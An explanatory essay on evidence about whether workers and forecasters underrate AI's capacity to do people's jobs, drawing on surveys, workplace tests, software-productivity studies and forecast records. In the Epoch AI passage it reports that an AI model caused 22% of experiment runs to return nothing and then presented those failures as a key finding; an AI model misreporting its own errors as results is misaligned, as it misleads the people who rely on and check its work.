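1. Each worker named an occupation and estimated what percentage of its core tasks machines could do.
2. A randomly chosen group then saw the percentage from a German government research institute, whose experts had judged whether existing technology could fully automate each task.
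3. All the workers estimated the percentage for the tasks they did themselves, and answered questions about their worries and their plans for training.

At the first step, 67.5% of the workers guessed too low by the experts' standard and 21.4% guessed too high. In occupations where machines could do less than half the tasks, the median guess was 20% and the median expert figure was 25%. In the other occupations, the median guess was 30% and the median expert figure was 75%.

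The workers whose jobs were most at risk were the most mistaken about that risk, as a critic would predict. But the same would happen if nobody knew much about automation and everyone guessed a risk of about a quarter, because that guess is nearly right for a safe occupation and far too low for a threatened one. Workers in the more automatable occupations were also a little less confident in their answers, which suggests that some of them knew they were guessing.

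Seeing the experts' figure changed workers' minds somewhat. In highly automatable occupations, workers who didn't see it thought machines could do 30.3% of their own tasks, and those who did see it gave an estimate 12.9 points higher. In safer occupations, seeing the figure lowered the estimate by 2.4 points. People determined not to believe bad news would probably not have raised their estimates so much after seeing one sentence and a chart.

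Across all occupations, though, the information closed only about 28% of the gap between workers' estimates for their own jobs and the experts' figures for their occupations. Workers may not have revised their estimates further because of motivated reasoning, or because, as Lergetporer and colleagues point out, they know which tasks they actually do. The experts' figure gives every core task the same weight, regardless of how much time workers spend on it. If machines already do much of the automatable work, most workers will spend their time on the rest, and their lower estimates could be right.

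The experts' figures may also be wrong. Since the experiment, economists have begun using language models to rate how exposed each occupation is to AI. IZA World of Labor reports that when researchers gave four leading models the same task descriptions, the share of occupations rated as highly exposed ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. A worker who thinks her job is safe could therefore be underrating the risk according to one model but not another.

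The information had modest effects on workers' plans. Workers who didn't see it put their chance of taking a substantial training course within two years at 40.7% on average, and their chance of retraining for another occupation at 27.1%. Seeing it raised these by 2.3 and 3.4 percentage points, and by about five points each in the highly automatable occupations. These were stated intentions, and nobody checked whether the workers enrolled. When asked which occupation they would retrain for, workers who had seen the information didn't choose less automatable ones.

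Better-educated workers didn't change their training plans. They tended to have less automatable occupations, so the news was less alarming for them, and their response isn't clear evidence of the denial that Turing expected of intellectuals. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT, when the experts thought machines could do every core task of an administrative employee and none of a social worker's. Lawyers or programmers might respond differently to today's evidence.

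### Telling people it will be soon

In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 US adults forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation, but did not meaningfully change when they expected job losses to happen or how much they supported retraining schemes or a universal basic income.

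The forecasts therefore affected people's mood a little but barely changed their beliefs. This could be denial or ordinary caution. People have heard many forecasts about AI and may give little weight to one more. They may also expect firms to take years to replace anyone after the technology arrives. Many of the German workers did change their beliefs, but they had received a figure about their own occupation, which is harder to dismiss as somebody else's problem.

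### Resisting a machine because it works

Many people who are hostile to AI don't deny that it can do people's work. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think AI would replace human labour rather than create more of it, and those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in politics about technology. The researchers found the same pattern in experiments where they described AI as either replacing or creating labour, so the belief probably contributes to both.

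The survey found that Europeans generally expect AI to replace workers. Its findings about democracy concern how this belief affects people's political attitudes. They don't show that anyone underrates AI, and if anything they show that pessimism about jobs does harm even when it is correct. LMU, the university in Munich, quotes Granulo as saying that communication could change people's beliefs about AI and jobs, for example by stressing that democratic choices can shape the outcome.

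In one survey, the people who most wanted to hold AI back were those who expected it to be able to do people's jobs. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes the survey, in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues questioned about 6,000 adults in the US and Canada. People who saw AI as a threat tended to expect firms to use it to replace workers, and they favoured policies to delay or stop job losses. More optimistic people expected AI to assist workers and preferred policies that fund retraining.

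Resistance to AI at work can look like disbelief. In *Why Gen AI Feels So Threatening to Workers*, an article for Harvard Business Review, Hermann, Puntoni and Morewedge (2026) argue that many employees feel generative AI threatens their competence, autonomy and sense of belonging, and that they respond with disengagement, avoidance and sometimes covert opposition. According to Insights@Questrom, a Boston University site, the article also blames poor management of the change and a lack of training.

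This account describes how employees feel and behave, but we can learn little from it about what they believe. A lawyer who never opens her firm's new program may think it is useless, or she may have seen it quickly do work that took her years to learn.

How a firm treats its employees also affects how safe they feel. Makridis found that workers who strongly agreed that their employer cared about their wellbeing, or that they felt respected at work, were about six or seven points less likely to fear that AI would take their jobs. A kind manager may be less likely to dismiss people because of AI, so employees who trust their manager can reasonably feel safe even if they think AI is very capable.

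For this reason, none of the questions about losing one's job measures denial very well. CNBC (2026) came closer in a May survey with SurveyMonkey, in which over half of workers said AI would eventually be able to do at least some parts of their job as well as they could. But even a lawyer who thinks AI will only ever be good at formatting footnotes would agree with that. To find denial, a pollster would have to ask workers which parts of their job they think AI can't do, and then test AI on those parts.

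## Whether machines' record at work supports the doubters

Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own employees' work. Its staff chose tasks they do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the models' output by hand against the standard they apply to one another. None of the six models that Hong tested in November 2026 met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Someone who reads these results and doubts that machines can replace her may just be following the evidence.

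Hong and colleagues explained after an earlier round in October that a score of 65% means the output met 65% of the items on a checklist, and that Epoch would send back any employee's work with that score. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A person has to catch such a mistake, which takes much of the skill needed to run the experiment. The models could hardly do this checking themselves, because in November they preferred their own output to better work by people.

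Epoch's staff were judging whether machines could do their jobs, and Turing expected people in that position to make excuses. But anyone can check whether 22% of the runs came back empty. A more serious problem is that Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If testers remove each task that a model masters, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail.

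Tests of other work also show low scores, though scores on one have risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how AI agents did on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with human judges comparing each agent's work with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test first came out, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. The centre warns about the dangers of AI, so it has a reason to stress the sixfold rise, but a doubter can point out that Claude Fable 5 still fell short of the professional on about five projects in six. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) found that the best model scored only 12% on high-value work in fields such as law, finance and chip design, though they designed the test to be hard for the best models.

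### A powerful technology that spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the doubters' best case without denying that the models are impressive. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed how people live and work, and reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. Their doubt is mainly about how quickly AI will change the economy.

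Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. In his slides, Narayanan also separates early adoption from adaptation. A law firm adopts the tool when it buys licences, but adapting takes much longer, because it means changing who drafts documents, who checks them and how the firm charges clients. Similarly, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

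Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences, and say it lags decades behind what the technology can do. They also think exam results are poor evidence of economic impact. Passing the bar exam shows that a model can answer bar exam questions, but lawyers spend their days on other work. Some of AI's admirers also distinguish tasks from jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but notes that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

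Reliability is another obstacle. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which Narayanan, Kapoor and others propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because it has lagged behind accuracy. Suppose two programs each get 90 contracts out of 100 right. One always fails on contracts with a foreign party, so the senior partner can give those to a person and leave the rest to the program. The other fails on a different ten each time, so somebody has to check all 100 and the program saves much less work.

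When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some of them took it as support for the idea that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these users may not have understood the idea. It concerns how people take up a technology, so better models alone, including an excellent GPT-5, wouldn't refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing a book on the idea for publication in 2027, so they have a stake in its being right.

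*AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay it criticizes is popular because "people would like it to be true, myself included". That may explain why people share the essay, but it is no reason to think that AI will diffuse quickly.

A better objection is that people are taking up AI quickly. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that frequent use isn't adaptation. Fisher (2025), in *Everybody's using AI. So why isn't productivity budging?*, cites a survey from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which AI saved workers 2.8% of their time, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. But this figure predates the agents that now complete whole tasks.

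### From written code to finished software

Software is a good place to look for larger effects because programmers adopted AI early and record nearly everything they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They counted commits, small bundles of related changes to a program. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases, the finished versions that people can install, by 30%.

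The gap between 180% and 30% makes the machines look slightly worse than they should. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents cannot release software directly. A fairer comparison is between 140% and 30%, which is still a large gap.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing and testing. A machine can therefore be superb at one part of a job and change total output much less. Suppose a release takes 20 days, seven of them spent writing code. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast, it takes two and a half days and the release takes 15 and a half, so the team can make 29% more releases a year. Even if writing the code took no time, the other 13 days would limit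 the gain to 54%.

They also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps were being released, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data can't show which. The researchers had internal records from Microsoft, which sells some of these tools, but this result would do little to help Microsoft sell them. The data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

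### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes submitted for review. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

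Developers can cheat on a target like this by splitting one change into two, but the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers also worked only about one more day a month. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, although one would expect it to if developers were rushing out bad code.

It is less clear how much of the doubling in output AI caused. Researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with colleagues' output over the same months, and estimated that AI had raised output by about 50%. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so it could have come from better models or from something unrelated to AI. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was clearly distinguishable from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that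 grows with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. In code from before 2022, the gain was small and could have been due to chance.

The company set no limit on spending for AI tools, and its leaders pushed hard for their use, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry. The company supplied data but took no part in the analysis. He has since joined Microsoft, but someone trying to sell AI tools would be unlikely to include these cautions.

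This finding is compatible with Demirer's, although the two seem to conflict. Demirer and colleagues also found that pull requests rose to about 2.5 times their earlier number. Demirer's smaller figure is for releases, which He and colleagues did not count.

A firm can get past the human bottleneck by letting programs review code, as this company did for much of its code when its reviewers couldn't keep up. The share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Demirer's 13 days will shrink as well if the programs are good reviewers. Otherwise, undetected faults may be building up, since developers reverse only the bad changes they notice.

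Earlier studies found smaller gains, or none. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that an AI assistant helped 5,172 customer support workers resolve 15% more problems an hour. The least experienced improved most, while the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. Dubach recounts a METR trial of early 2025 tools in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Doubters who rely on that trial are citing old tools, but it also shows that people's own reports can overstate AI's usefulness.

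### The missing white-collar jobs

If machines were taking over thinking work, employment figures might show it. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that two American organisations, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than there would have been if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly reduced hiring rather than laid people off.

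AI is named as a possible cause of the missing jobs, but the count can't show that it is the cause, because it compares the real economy with an imaginary one that stayed on its old trend. A small change in the assumed trend can change the count a lot. For example, if there were 60 million white-collar jobs in early 2020, assuming growth of 1.5% a year when 1.2% was right would by itself create about 1.3 million missing jobs by late 2026.

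The timing also suggests other causes. In April 2023 ChatGPT was less than six months old, and few firms could have replaced anyone with it. Interest rates had just risen sharply, and many technology firms had overhired during the pandemic. AI may have contributed more since then. Better evidence would be a fall in hiring for the occupations whose tasks AI does best, at firms that had adopted it but not at similar firms that hadn't.

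Even that would not show why the firms had stopped hiring. A manager who expects AI to do a junior lawyer's work next year may leave the post empty now, and the AI may then turn out to be bad at the work.

RAISE US also has an interest in the answer. According to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), two dozen large companies and philanthropies back it to help workers train for an economy with AI. Its work would seem less urgent if the jobs had disappeared for a reason other than AI.

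Productivity figures are similarly hard to interpret. In March 2026, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains from AI were starting to show in economy-wide data, though he did not treat this as final. In October, Benjamin Todd, who thinks AI is advancing very fast, still saw no large effect on GDP or employment.

### Forecasts that were too low

The doubters do worse on forecasts of what AI would be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18.

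| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
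| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize, in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one of those problems, on the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis.

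Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, so he has a reason to emphasise that others were too cautious. He also chose which forecasts to score. But he counts his own misses, two of which are in the table.

Most of these measures are test scores, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not try to predict. The share of work tasks done with AI's help is closer to their subject, and it also exceeded the forecast, but by only 1.7 percentage points. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect on GDP and employment by now.

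Other collections of forecasts show the opposite error. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work a man can do". In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), four of five settled predictions were too optimistic, including that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The archive excludes correct predictions by design, and the ledger covers the most prominent ones, so neither shows how often experts exaggerate. Some of these predictions may also have been wrong only about timing. By April 2026, the company that He and colleagues studied labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

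### One surprise or many

Ten forecasts that all turn out too low are hardly better evidence of bias than one if they all depend on the same uncertain event. Suppose AI's score on each of ten tests will rise by either 10 or 30 points in the next year, depending on whether a recent burst of progress lasts. A forecaster who thinks the two equally likely predicts a rise of 20 points on every test. If the burst lasts, all ten forecasts will be too low, but she will have made only one reasonable guess about one uncertain event.

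Todd gives two reasons for his early errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and since nobody knew whether that would continue, he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also says he did not fully appreciate how steady progress makes low scores multiply, an error much like exponential growth bias. By his account, he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards.

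Learning of this kind is a better sign than the direction of the errors. A forecaster who was only surprised should raise her next forecasts, which should then be too high about as often as too low.

Superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than AI experts did. If fear of losing one's job had caused the errors, the experts should have done worse, since AI had begun to do their own research. Superforecasters more likely erred by assuming that the world changes slowly, a habit that usually serves them well. But the experts also knew more about AI, and that may have outweighed any fear.

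### Two questions about the future

For *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic asked its own staff and US adults whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected it, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much higher standard in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

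A person could agree with both Anthropic's staff and the panel, because an AI could make one great discovery in biology by 2030 and still be worse than a good divorce lawyer at reading a frightened client. The date for "every occupation" depends on the last one machines master. The assumption also excludes everyone's doubts about whether this will happen this century, so the dates may make the panel sound more confident than it is.

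Anthropic's staff know their models well, but they chose to work there and may own shares in it. The panel has less to gain from a particular answer, but superforecasters and experts have both recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. Neither group's record covers a question like the panel's, because nobody has yet seen AI take over every office job.

### Results that would count against each side

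A slow year for the economy in 2027 would do little to settle the dispute, because Todd has expected slow effects so far, and so have Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change in hospitals, courts and banks to take decades. They would be wrong if any of these institutions handed whole jobs to AI within a few years without making errors more often or having to rehire.

People who doubt the machines' performance should become less doubtful if a model meets Epoch's full standard on most of Epoch's tasks, counting those it has dropped, or if software releases and their use begin to rise as fast as the amount of code. Success in a few firms with unlimited budgets would be weaker evidence.

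The enthusiasts' case would weaken if test scores kept climbing until 2030 while the share of freelance projects that AI completes to a professional standard stayed near 16%. It would also weaken if the company that doubled its output had to spend the next two years repairing code that no person had read.
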